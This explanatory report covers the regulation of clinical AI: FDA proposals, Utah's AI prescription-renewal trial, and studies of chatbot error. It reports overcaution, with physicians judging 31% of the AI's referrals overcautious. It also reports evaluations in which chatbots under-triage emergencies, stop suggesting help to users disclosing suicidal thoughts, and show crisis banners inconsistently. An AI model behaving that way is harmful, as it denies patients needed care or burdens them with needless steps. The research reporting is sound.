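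Reviewing a sample is much weaker protection against rare and serious errors. If clinicians read a random 5% of conversations, they will on average see one dangerous mistake for every 20 the software makes. Wrenfield's urgency software, without its added controls, would miss 1.4 heart attacks a year, so its reviewers would need about 14 years to see one. If 500 services of the same size used the product and sent their samples to one team, that team would see a missed heart attack after only about ten days. Pooling makes detection much faster, but about 20 patients would still have received the wrong advice by then.

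The trade therefore makes sense for poison ivy but much less for chest pain. If a test with 100 actors could reveal a failure within a week, it is better to find it that way than among patients.

In *Regulating a Moving Target*, device regulation specialist Lenz (2026) doubts that the FDA will accept less certainty before sale. Lenz also thinks the premarket ideas fit the agency's existing processes, while some of the postmarket ideas may need new legal authority. If so, the FDA could give up evidence it can demand now in return for monitoring it might struggle to enforce, although it already has some power over monitoring through the special controls for Class II devices.

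### A confidential file on the foundation model

The FDA also suggests that foundation model developers could voluntarily submit a master file, which the agency would keep confidential. The file might describe the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, known failures in health care, results for different groups of people, and the developer's commitments to announce updates. With the developer's permission, a device maker could refer to the file in its own application. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the FDA could use the same information across many submissions. A master file would not authorise the model for any medical use. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that the device maker would still have to demonstrate safety and effectiveness independently.

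The FDA recognises that developers have little incentive to disclose this information and asks what would make a voluntary file useful. Innolitics thinks developers might use it to attract medical customers. That could work for companies that compete for health care business, but others may see little reason to reveal where their training data came from. For Wrenfield's product maker, the most valuable part may be the commitment to announce updates, which the maker could also get in a contract. Innolitics advises makers to negotiate notice of changes and the right to stay on a fixed version of the model.

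### What the comments asked for

The comment period closed on 19 October. RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 comments with widely varying advice. Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026) lists patients, providers and device companies among the commenters.

Provider groups have lobbied the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of their devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). The argument is strong for the ten elements, which few clinics could test, and for pooled monitoring. It is weaker for local conditions, because the maker doesn't know that Wrenfield's nurses are away at weekends. The American Medical Association has called for risk-based oversight that protects patients while supporting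 innovation, a position compatible with the grid.

The Chamber supports the two scales but thinks the FDA hasn't explained how to place a device on them. It asks for objective criteria, with worked examples from different areas of medicine, so that makers of similar products don't rate them differently. It also wants examples of when shadow deployment would give reliable enough evidence to support a review.

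Responses to an earlier FDA request for comments on monitoring AI devices had split in a similar way. Healthcare Dive reported that patients wanted stronger reporting after devices were sold and medical groups wanted manufacturers to do that reporting, while device companies wanted the FDA to keep to its existing rules.

### Missing thresholds and disputed authority

Covington's first criticism is that the paper doesn't help developers determine whether their software is a device. The FDA acknowledges that some or all of the generative tools now used in health care may fall outside its device oversight, but doesn't elaborate. The Chamber wants the agency to decide whether each function is a device before applying the grid.

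A discussion paper couldn't change the statutory definition, and the FDA's January guidance on decision support already covers many cases, including software that advises patients. The criticism therefore doesn't apply to Wrenfield's urgency advice, which is clearly a device function, but it still applies to general chatbots, whose advice about chest pain the FDA might never place on the grid.

Covington also notes that it is unclear how the grid maps onto Classes I to III. The Chamber, by contrast, warns against letting the grid become a new classification system, pointing out that established legal rules determine the class, predicate and premarket route. It also fears sharp jumps in the evidence required. If general information needed only a retrospective test but directive advice needed a prospective study, a company might replace "Go to hospital now" with "These symptoms sometimes indicate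 a heart attack", which could be worse for the patient.

The Chamber is probably right about the law, and requirements that rise gradually would reduce the temptation to reword advice. But a company building a triage tool needs to know whether to expect Class II or Class III, because the class could determine whether it can afford to start. Until the FDA publishes worked examples, the first applicants will learn their class case by case.

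The other dispute is over who has authority over software that does a doctor's work. States license doctors, and federal law bars the FDA from interfering with a practitioner's decision to use a legally marketed device on a patient. If software takes a history, judges urgency and prescribes, a test of its competence resembles a licensing exam. The FDA's paper cites a proposal by Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel for licensing clinical AI.

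The FDA can reply that the protection belongs to human practitioners and that a product intended to diagnose or treat disease is a device, however much its work resembles a doctor's. The comparison with medical training is about how the product is tested, and FDA authorisation would not be a licence to practise. That reply supports the FDA's power to examine Wrenfield's renewal software. But the software could pass every test and still have no legal power to issue a prescription, because that power comes from state law, and so far only Utah has let an AI system renew prescriptions.

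## Judging AI as a practitioner: Utah's prescription renewal trial

A new doctor in the United States passes exams, treats patients under supervision for years, and gets more independence as her supervisors see what she can do. Software that does part of a doctor's job could be given independence the same way. Utah has been trying this since January 2026, when it let an AI system made by the company Doctronic renew prescriptions, at first with a physician checking every one. The plan is for physicians to check fewer as evidence builds up.

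### A licence for software

The FDA's discussion paper cites a proposal to license clinical AI, which Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel published in the medical journal JAMA in 2026. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, has made a similar case. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, he argues that AI tools increasingly function like clinicians and need common standards for when they are ready to practise, as doctors have had since medicine standardised its training. He told Perrone that Utah was in effect "giving something that is not human a medical license".

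Licensing usually gives an authority more continuing oversight than device authorisation does. A licensing board can investigate a single complaint, restrict what a doctor may do or revoke the licence. *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides Utah officials prepared for the state's medical board, describes a similar model for software. The FDA would evaluate the software's training, the state would monitor a "digital residency", and the licensing authority would police the software for as long as it practised. This would combine the FDA's proposed competence tests with the states' control over who may practise. The model is one of four hypotheses in the slides, along with supervision by a collaborating physician, structured clinical trials, and monitoring throughout the software's life.

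The comparison with a trainee is weakest on change and scale. A company can replace its model overnight, whereas a resident remains the same person. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, warns of "scope creep", in which a vendor makes significant changes to an accepted tool with less scrutiny than it faced at the start. A software fault can also affect every patient who uses the tool, while a resident's bad habit harms only her own patients. A sensible licence for software would therefore cover one version doing one task, much like a device authorisation.

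### What the state waived

Utah runs its trial in a regulatory sandbox, a time-limited arrangement in which an authority waives some rules for a supervised trial. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which is the signed version despite its title. The parties completed it on 24 October 2025, and the state made it public on 6 January 2026 in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026).

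Under the agreement, the state's Division of Professional Licensing will not enforce the rules against unlicensed practice while the AI renews prescriptions within agreed limits. It makes a similar promise to any physician who acts only as the named prescriber on these renewals and has no direct contact with the patient. Federal law and privacy law still apply, and patients keep their right to sue.

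The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a licensed physician as standing behind every renewal and the licensing standards for such clinicians as "untouched". That is hard to reconcile with the signed waiver, in which the division agreed not to discipline a physician merely for lending a name to the AI's decision. A harmed patient could still sue, but Utah has suspended some of the discipline that gives a medical licence its meaning. In its place, the state can end the trial at any time and for any reason.

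### How a renewal works

The patient opens an account, proves her identity through an outside service and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software matches the name, reads the dose and checks the Surescripts pharmacy network for a newer prescription. If it finds one with a different dose or schedule, the case goes to a physician licensed in Utah.

Otherwise the software asks which condition the drug treats and whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests. It then either sends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days to the pharmacy or passes the case to a physician. The pharmacist can see that an AI produced the renewal and can refer it to one of Doctronic's physicians, and the patient can ask for a human at any point. The woman with the cough would have a better chance with this software than with a short form,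 because it asks about side effects.

The agreement lists 192 drugs, including contraceptives, blood thinners and common medicines for blood pressure, cholesterol, depression, asthma and diabetes. It excludes controlled substances. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, the list also leaves out injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring.

The claim about monitoring is wrong. Doctors routinely use blood tests to monitor patients on two of the listed drugs, lisinopril and levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone. In the same memorandum, the department proposed a blood test within 30 days of the first refill for chlorthalidone, another drug on the list. It also proposed tighter rules for three blood thinners, with questions about bleeding before every refill and a physician visit at about day 90. The state has since removed flecainide, which treats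 irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a sedative in some headache tablets.

### Three phases, and what the 250 counts

The agreement sets out how supervision loosens:

1. In phase one, a physician reviews every decision for the first 250 patients before the renewal goes to the pharmacy.
2. In phase two, the software sends renewals itself, and a physician reviews every decision for the next 1,000 patients afterwards.
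3. In phase three, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month. They also analyse the escalated cases every quarter and the whole system once a year.

The signed agreement sets phase one at 250 patients in total and requires a review of every phase-two decision. Some press accounts differ from it. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* put phase one at 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* described phase two as a 10% sample.

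The state later changed the first rule. Each group of medicines now moves to the next phase separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and only with the office's approval. The drug list has nine classes. If those are the groups, phase one needs 2,250 reviewed renewals. That would take nearly three years at the pace of the first nine months, when the AI completed fewer than 600 renewals. The initial term ran for 12 months, to October 2026, and the office can extend it by a year up to twice. Some of the less common groups might never reach phase two.

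The agreement names the measures for each phase, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no pass mark. Utah has been stricter with newer trials in which an AI diagnoses and treats, such as Nolla Health's service for mild acne. At first, two independent physicians approve every prescription. To move on, the software must reach at least 95% agreement with physicians over hundreds of cases and never miss a condition, such as pregnancy, that must always block the prescription. A severe adverse event sends it back to full human review. Because the software can lose its independence as well as gain it, this is much closer to how a hospital treats a trainee.

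### The first five months

In May 2026 the state published results from phase one. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, on the remaining 9%. They judged 69% of the referrals appropriate and 31% overcautious. Overall, physicians agreed with the software on about 85% of requests (72 × 0.91 + 28 × 0.69 ≈ 85).

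A second physician reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned. Fierce Healthcare reports that at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. This method favors the software, because the second review could raise that percentage but not lower it.

The state told the medical board that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with one another. That is the right comparison, since doctors differ on many renewals. But only the disputed cases got a second opinion, so the results can't show how often two doctors would agree on ordinary ones.

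The reviews can also miss problems, because the physicians judged each renewal on the information that the software had gathered. If it didn't find out that a patient had a new cough, the physician reading the record wouldn't know either, and the two would agree. The American College of Physicians told the medical board in June that agreement rates alone don't establish safety. It asked for tests of whether the software misses clinically significant problems, and for independent, peer-reviewed evidence before any renewal goes out without a physician's approval.

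The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians. In a March commentary, summarised in Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), Mello criticised the lack of any plan for independent evaluation. The state has since begun an independent evaluation, which includes checking the data Doctronic reported.

Other evidence is reassuring but limited. About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received no reports of serious safety incidents, and Doctronic had rated its disagreements with physicians as minor-to-moderate risk at most. A third-party red team, which attacks a system to find weaknesses, found potential vulnerabilities, though the office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit.

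Doctronic's main pre-launch evidence was a study by its own staff of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits. The software's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of them, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. Those figures are impressive for diagnosis, but renewing a prescription depends on a different question, whether a drug that was right last year is still right.

Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since physicians had found many of its referrals overcautious. That may well help patients, but the reviews of the more cautious version would no longer apply to the software in use, so the count of 250 ought to start again.

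### What 250 clean reviews can show

If physicians review 250 renewals and find no harmful ones, the 95% upper bound on the true rate of harmful renewals is about 1.2%. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)²⁵⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 1.2%. A higher rate would probably have produced at least one harmful renewal. Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives approximately the same bound (3/250 = 1.2%).

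The 250 clean reviews can't rule out a rate of 1.2%, which would mean 240 harmful renewals out of 20,000. The true number could be zero, and nothing in the trial suggests that it is anywhere near 240.

| Reviewed renewals, none harmful | 95% upper bound | Harmful renewals still possible in 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 250 (phase one as signed) | 1.2% | 240 |
| 1,250 (phases one and two as signed) | 0.24% | 48 |
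| 2,250 (nine groups of 250, taken together) | 0.13% | 27 |

The table treats each patient as one renewal. It also assumes that the reviewed renewals resemble the later ones, which is why the change to separate groups matters. Only five of the 192 drugs are blood thinners or related medicines. If requests were spread evenly across the list, about seven of the first 250 would have been for these drugs, and seven reviews that found no harm would still be consistent with a harm rate as high as 35%. Under the original rule, blood thinners could have moved to phase two on that evidence, so the new rule is much safer, though slower.

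The calculation also makes the generous assumption that reviewers recognise harm when they see it. A physician who approves a renewal can't know that the patient's kidneys will fail to clear the drug two months later. Doctronic must report any adverse outcome it becomes aware of, but it may not learn of one if the patient goes to a hospital that doesn't know about the company.

Phase three would do little to close the gap, because physicians who read only 5–10% of renewals will miss most rare harms and see the rest after patients have received the drugs.

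Hospitals don't demand this sort of proof from a resident either. They accept the uncertainty partly because she has general medical training, can notice something that no protocol mentions, and sees a limited number of patients. There is less reason to trust software that handles a whole state's renewals in the same way, so the number of supervised cases should rise with the number of patients it will serve.

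### The medical board's call to stop

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the trial only after it had begun. In a letter of 20 April, signed by 11 of its 14 members, the board strongly recommended suspending the trial immediately. Like the American College of Physicians, it argued that each refill needs a fresh clinical assessment, and it added that patients who renew without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

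The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a physician was reviewing every renewal, so the trial already met the standard of care. They added that several medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch, that the board's role was advisory, and that such letters should result from public meetings.

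The reply was a good answer to the demand for an immediate halt, because in phase one a physician had to approve every renewal. It did much less to answer the board's main worry about refills without a physician's assessment, which phases two and three would allow. Mello raises the related concern that doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in for a check-up, and an easy renewal removes the reason to come. The agreement doesn't measure this effect.

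The state later made concessions to the board, which now has a working group on AI that meets regularly with the office. Officials have also asked the board to help evaluate about 40 new proposals.

### The argument over health records

Doctronic's software has access to records of which drugs a pharmacy dispensed, but not necessarily to the patient's medical record, so it can miss important information. The Utah Department of Commerce gives the example of a patient on a common type of antidepressant who has since been diagnosed with bipolar disorder, which a pharmacy record wouldn't show. The department conceded that medical records are most informative for long-term illness, which is what the trial covers.

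The department considered three options in May. The strictest would allow a renewal only if Doctronic could retrieve the patient's record or the patient accepted a free telehealth appointment. The loosest would change nothing. The department recommended the middle option, in which Doctronic urges patients to share records or book the appointment and notes the reason if they refuse.

The department bases its argument on access to care and on what other services already do. About 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and a strict rule might shut out the people who most need an easier way to renew prescriptions. Utah pharmacists can already dispense an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the quantity last dispensed, without the prescriber's authorisation. The department also cites estimates linking missed medication to about 125,000 American deaths a year.

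The pharmacist comparison is weaker than it looks, because an emergency refill covers a patient only until they can reach the prescriber, while Doctronic's renewals are meant to replace that contact for a time. The 125,000 deaths include people who stopped taking their drugs because of cost, side effects or forgetfulness, and quicker renewals would help only some of them. The free appointment is the best part of the strict option, since it would give patients without a doctor the assessment they lack. The state should have required that appointment for drugs that need blood tests.

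### The FDA stands back

The state's waiver doesn't exempt Doctronic from federal device law, which probably covers its software, and the agreement makes the company responsible for getting any federal permission it needs. But AP's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene.

While the FDA holds back, the state's agreement is the main check on the software before patients use it. The FDA's signal is also a fragile basis for a business, because it isn't an authorisation and a later FDA leadership could read the statute differently. The office describes its trials as complementing federal oversight, but for now there can be little federal oversight to complement.

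### What medical boards elsewhere want

State medical boards license and discipline doctors. Their national body, the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB, 2024), said in its policy that boards have limited power to regulate AI as a tool but are the only agencies with explicit authority over the physicians who use it. On that view, a board could discipline a doctor who signed a bad AI draft but would have no one to discipline when software acted alone.

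By May 2026 the federation was looking at that gap and had asked a new working group to examine AI that performs what may be the practice of medicine with little or no direct physician supervision (FSMB, 2026). In December it called for tighter oversight and accountability for tools that diagnose conditions or renew prescriptions, and for standards like those for physicians. Landi (2026) notes that the recommendations could have major implications for companies building such tools, but only if state boards adopt them.

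Others oppose licensing AI at all. Washington State's medical commission is drafting a policy that only humans can hold a licence, according to the Brad Sherman Regulatory Conference's *AI and Healthcare Regulation in 2026* (2026). The American Medical Association takes the same position in *Who can be licensed as a physician?*. Its October framework doesn't rule out staged independence, but holds that AI must earn clinical authority through evidence, as reported by Bruce (2026) in *AMA*.

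In July, eleven organisations went further and signed Public Citizen's *Group Sign on Letter to the Federation of State Medical Boards* (2026), which asks the federation to push boards to oppose AI renewals until their legality and safety are reviewed further. Public Citizen argues that software takes on no professional duties, so every prescription should remain attributable to a licensed clinician. Utah formally meets that demand by putting a physician's name on every renewal, but in phase three the physician may never have seen the renewal.

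Both camps want someone to answer for the software's mistakes, and a licence alone wouldn't provide that. Suspending a program hurts the company that sells it, but doesn't deter the software itself or compensate a patient. Whatever the permission is called, it should therefore bind the company and require it to carry insurance. Utah now requires insurance or self-insurance. Its officials also objected to Doctronic's terms of service, which denied liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months' fees, whichever was greater.

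### Disclosure and AI therapy

Most states have no sandbox for clinical AI, but many have considered narrower laws, and legislators have introduced hundreds of health AI bills since 2024. California's Assembly Bill 3030, in force since January 2025, requires clinics to disclose when they use generative AI to write to patients about clinical matters and to explain how to reach a human. It exempts messages that a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed. Utah's 2024 AI law requires disclosure when someone deals with AI in a regulated occupation, and a 2025 law limits what mental health chatbots may do with users' personal information. Illinois went further in August 2025 and banned AI from making therapeutic decisions in mental health care, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. If Wrenfield had patients in California, it would have to label the urgency advice in configuration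 B but not the nurse's edited drafts in configuration A.

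## Risks to patients

Under California's disclosure rule, Wrenfield's patients would learn that software wrote their urgency advice, but not how often such advice is wrong. The many error rates published for health chatbots since 2025 range from below 3% to about 75%. Much of that spread comes from differences in what researchers counted as an error and what they tested. Some sent questions to a bare language model, others tested a finished product, and very few followed real patients.

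A harm can start in the model, in the product or in the way a clinic and its patients use the product. At Wrenfield, the same harm could arise in any of these places:

| Harm | Fault in the model | Fault in the product | Fault in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or missing advice | The model doesn't connect a cough with lisinopril | The software doesn't pass on the medication list | The patient leaves a medicine off her list |
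| Under-triage | The model treats chest tightness as heartburn | The software never asks about breathlessness | The patient reads "within a day" and waits until Monday |
| Missed mental health crisis | The model overlooks an indirect hint of suicide | The crisis helpline banner doesn't appear | Nobody reads the alerts at weekends |
| Unequal care | The model judges some dialects less accurately | The service works only in English | Wrenfield closes its phone line |
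| Loss of privacy | The model repeats private text from its training data | The software keeps conversations for longer than necessary | A relative reads the messages on a shared phone |

Replacing the model would fix only the faults in the model and leave the rest to the product maker and Wrenfield.

### Wrong or missing advice

In an electronic consultation, a primary care doctor writes to a specialist, who replies from the record without seeing the patient. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) describes a test built from 100 such cases at Stanford Health Care, across ten specialties. The researchers listed 4,249 actions a doctor might plausibly take, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. Three board-certified physicians rated whether each action would help or harm the patient, and an error counted as severe only if all three agreed.

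The researchers ran the cases through 20 language models and four clinical tools that search the medical literature before answering. The advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend an essential test.

Wu and colleagues also scored doing nothing, which had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases. Every system they tested did better, but a clinic whose patients can already reach a doctor should compare the software with the doctor.

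The omission figures are probably somewhat too high. The automated scoring often counted implied advice as missing, and many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might add without prompting. However, the models did worse when the researchers added irrelevant details, such as an unrelated past illness. Patients writing to a telehealth service routinely include such details.

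Error rates are lower for simpler questions. According to *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), Draelos and colleagues found unsafe answers to 5–13% of 222 patient questions, depending on which of four models answered. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* generally found no major harmful errors in the studies it reviewed, though there were some inaccuracies. Those studies mostly assessed how well a model communicates, so they were less likely than Wu and colleagues' study to catch a missing test.

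Harm also depends on whether anyone acts on the advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports on a tool for clinicians in African primary care. Evaluators judged that 115 of the tool's responses (7.8%) contained potentially harmful recommendations and that 37 of these raised major safety concerns. Clinicians appeared to have followed 25 of the 115 in full.

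A study with real patients comes closer to ordinary telehealth. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 patients of a Boston clinic described their symptoms by text chat to AMIE, a Google system, up to five days before an urgent care appointment. A doctor watched every chat live and never had to stop one, but with only 100 chats, the true rate of chats that need stopping could still be as high as about 3%.

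The supervising doctors spoke to patients three times: once to correct AMIE, which had placed a past operation in the future, once to rule out a possible emergency, and once to clarify when to seek emergency care. Eight weeks later, doctors checked the patients' charts and found that AMIE's list of possible diagnoses had included the final diagnosis, or something very close to it, for 88 of 98 patients. These results are encouraging, but the patients were at relatively low risk, because clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies and the researchers had excluded pregnant patients and mental health complaints.

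### Under-triage and over-triage

Typed messages make triage harder, since a man with asthma may not mention that he has to pause for breath.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer service for health questions, in January 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested it with 60 written cases whose urgency three physicians had already decided. Each case had 16 versions, which varied the patient's race and sex, barriers to care such as lack of insurance, and whether a friend or relative had played down the symptoms.

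In 33 of 64 responses to clear emergencies (52%), ChatGPT Health advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department. It also recommended more care than necessary in 83 of 128 responses (65%) to cases that needed only care at home. Most of those patients would have made an unnecessary appointment, and none would have gone to an emergency department.

The 52% under-triage rate comes from only two illnesses. Under-triage occurred in 28 of 32 responses about an asthma attack and 5 of 32 about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. It occurred in none of 128 responses about four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis. ChatGPT Health may therefore be worse at triaging emergencies that depend on how an illness is progressing than those with well-known warning signs.

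Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, suspected that the original test's exam-like format had affected its result. That test made the software choose one of four letters and forbade it to ask questions. The researchers gave the same 60 cases to six general models in several formats. In the original format, the models under-triaged the four emergency cases in 17% of responses. When the researchers rewrote the cases as patients' messages, the models under-triaged in 50% of prose answers and 21% of single-letter answers.

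All the prose answers that counted as under-triage recommended same-day care. Many added that the patient should go to the emergency department if, for example, a home blood test result was high. The four-letter scale had no category for such advice, so the scorers grouped it with advice to see a doctor within 48 hours.

The 52% is therefore a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT Health endangers its users. The reply doesn't show that the product is safe either, because Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not access ChatGPT Health in their region and tested other systems. Those systems also did badly in every format on an asthma case without test results, although the physician who audited the answers disagreed that the case needed emergency care. Advice to seek same-day care also depends on what care is available that day. A Wrenfield patient told on a Saturday to see someone that day would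 have to find another clinic.

A company's test of its own product is more useful for someone buying triage software. Patwardhan, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review*, evaluated the Personal Health Assistant made by their employer, Verily. The software asks adults about their symptoms remotely and recommends immediate care, a non-urgent appointment or self-care. Simulated patients talked to it in 772 invented cases, and panels of physicians who hadn't seen its answers judged the right level of care. Verily had set its limits before the test:

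| Error | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Advice too mild for an urgent case | Below 5% | 6.9% (28 of 406) |
| Self-care advice for a case that needed an appointment | Below 15% | 18.4% (56 of 305) |
| Advice more urgent than the case needed | Below 30% | 11.0% (40 of 364) |

In testing before launch, the product missed both of its limits for under-triage. The team appropriately published that result and called for further refinement.

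More than half of the test cases were urgent, so the percentages need adjusting before a clinic can use them. Suppose that 200 of Wrenfield's 10,000 yearly messages about symptoms were urgent. At Verily's rates, the software would under-triage about 14 of them and over-triage about 1,080 of the other 9,800. Patients and staff would see false alarms every day but a missed urgent case only about once a month, so complaints about the false alarms would push Wrenfield to make the software less cautious.

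Older triage tools also make mistakes. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* used ten cases, five of them emergencies. ChatGPT and Gemini, Google's chatbot, recognized all five emergencies, while the NHS 111 online symptom checker missed one. Both chatbots over-triaged a kidney infection. Five emergencies are far too few to rank the tools. Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, reviewed studies of rule-based triage software with real patients and found under-triage rates between 2% and 17%. The studies defined under-triage differently, so the range is little help in judging whether a language model would do better.

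How people use a tool can also lead to bad outcomes. In the randomised trial in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, the accuracy of people's own decisions about urgency rose from 53% to 65% with a symptom-checking app but stayed at about 54% with ChatGPT.

### Missed mental health crises

A clinician on a video call can stay on the line with someone in crisis while a colleague finds help, but a chatbot may not have the person's location. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025) notes that mental health services are short of staff and that human crisis services have barriers of their own. People use chatbots in a crisis partly for these reasons, and late at night they may have no other help available.

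Current models recognise most psychiatric emergencies when someone describes them fully. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) tested the models on messages based on 112 invented cases. The models under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%), each time advising an assessment within 24 to 48 hours. Of the 786 wrong answers at all levels of urgency, 763 were too cautious. Models that missed fewer emergencies tended to over-triage more.

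That trade-off suggests that much of the error comes from where each model sets the thresholds between levels of urgency. The researchers improved accuracy, without missing more emergencies, by relabelling each model's answers to correct for its usual bias. A product maker could make the same correction without replacing the model, but would have to check the result on new cases.

The messages in that test were typically longer than 500 words and contained every relevant fact, unlike most messages from people in crisis. *TherapyProbe* (2026) simulated conversations with three mental health chatbots that had passed tests that used direct statements of suicidal thoughts. All three failed when the simulated person revealed the same thoughts indirectly over several messages.

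A product maker's instructions to a chatbot can prevent some failures. In *SAFE-Teen*, Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 32,555 conversations between 18 chatbots and software simulating teenagers, using scenarios written by clinicians. A language model scored the replies against 22 safety criteria. The chatbots failed 43.3% of the criteria that applied, and 24.9% when their instructions gave the user's age and told them to focus on safety.

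The improvement was uneven. Failures involving emotional dependence, such as encouraging a teenager to rely on the chatbot, fell from 54% to 15%. Failures to respond properly to indirect signs of suicide risk stayed at 52%, and failures involving self-harm stayed close to 75%. Good instructions therefore don't seem to be enough for the most dangerous cases. However, a failed criterion, which could be a missing follow-up question, isn't the same as an injury.

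Many people refuse help at first, so a crisis conversation continues after the chatbot gives out a helpline number. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots, in which a user disclosed suicidal thoughts and then refused up to ten suggestions to seek help. Every chatbot suggested outside help at first. The average number of refusals per conversation after which a chatbot suggested help again ranged from 0.01 for Claude Opus 5.5 to 9.94 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. In all five cases where the researchers could compare two versions of a chatbot, the newer one stopped suggesting help sooner.

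How often a model asks about a user's safety isn't, by itself, a good measure of how safe the model is. Claude models asked about the user's safety in nearly every reply after a refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash rarely did so once the user had changed the subject. Only 2% of the replies that urged outside help asked what was stopping the person from getting it, a question central to suicide prevention courses. Nobody has yet tested which kind of response makes people more likely to get help. The researchers tested the models without the instructions a product would add, so a telehealth service could behave better or worse.

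ChatGPT Health has a separate safeguard, a banner linking to a crisis line. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that it appeared in only 4 of 14 cases involving suicidal thoughts. For a patient who had thought about taking a lot of pills, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the case contained only symptoms, and in none of 16 when it also included normal blood tests. This matters to Wrenfield because its software automatically attaches test results to patients' messages.

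### Unequal advice and unequal access

Language models learn from text that represents some people much better than others. *The Opportunities and Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health* (Lawrence, Schneider and colleagues at Google, 2024) notes that mental health research mostly reflects white, educated, wealthier people who speak English. *The Ethics of ChatGPT in Medicine and Healthcare* (Haltaufderheide and Ranisch, 2024), an earlier review of 53 papers, describes an experiment in which ChatGPT and another model showed racial bias affecting Black patients.

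Recent results are too uncertain to show whether ChatGPT Health is fair or biased across ethnic groups. It under-triaged 17.0% of Black patients and 14.3% of white patients in otherwise identical cases. Ramaswamy and colleagues calculated that the true difference could be from 8 percentage points in Black patients' favour to 14 points against them. In one ketoacidosis case, the software under-triaged four of eight Black patients and one of eight white patients. If race made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 28% of the time.

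Evidence on language, dialect and literacy is even weaker. Nepal and colleagues ran their crisis conversations only in English. Brodeur and colleagues required patients to have English as a primary language, and just over half of them felt extremely confident filling in medical forms. Alamoudi and colleagues reviewed four real-world studies. Three recorded patients' age and sex, but none compared triage accuracy between demographic groups.

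Home equipment may create another inequality. In the ChatGPT Health test, accuracy was 54.6% for cases with symptoms alone and 77.9% for those with findings such as blood pressure or laboratory results. A telehealth patient who can't afford a blood-pressure cuff might get worse advice. But most of the improvement came from less over-triage, and under-triage of emergencies was slightly higher in cases with such findings.

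Some patients cannot access the software. Patients in the AMIE study needed an account on the clinic's portal and a computer, not just a phone. People over 60 made more than half of the clinic's urgent care visits, but the participants tended to be younger. These requirements may be sensible in a small trial, but in a real service they would exclude many of the patients who most need care.

The problem grows as clinics move patients' first contact online. In England, patients submitted 8.3 million online consultation requests in October 2025, up from 2.7 million two years earlier, according to Alamoudi and colleagues. Three of the four studies in their review mentioned digital literacy as a possible barrier, but none measured it. An accuracy rate calculated from patients who managed to log in does not cover those who didn't. Wrenfield would learn more by counting the patients who abandon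 a symptom check and by keeping a phone line open for them.

### Privacy at a distance

A conversation about symptoms can reveal more than a medical record, because people add details about their family, work and sex lives. In telehealth it also leaves a written copy, which may be stored on the patient's phone and the servers of several companies. Someone at home may also read it. Mock and colleagues note that teenagers often fear that a health professional will call their parents about what they say.

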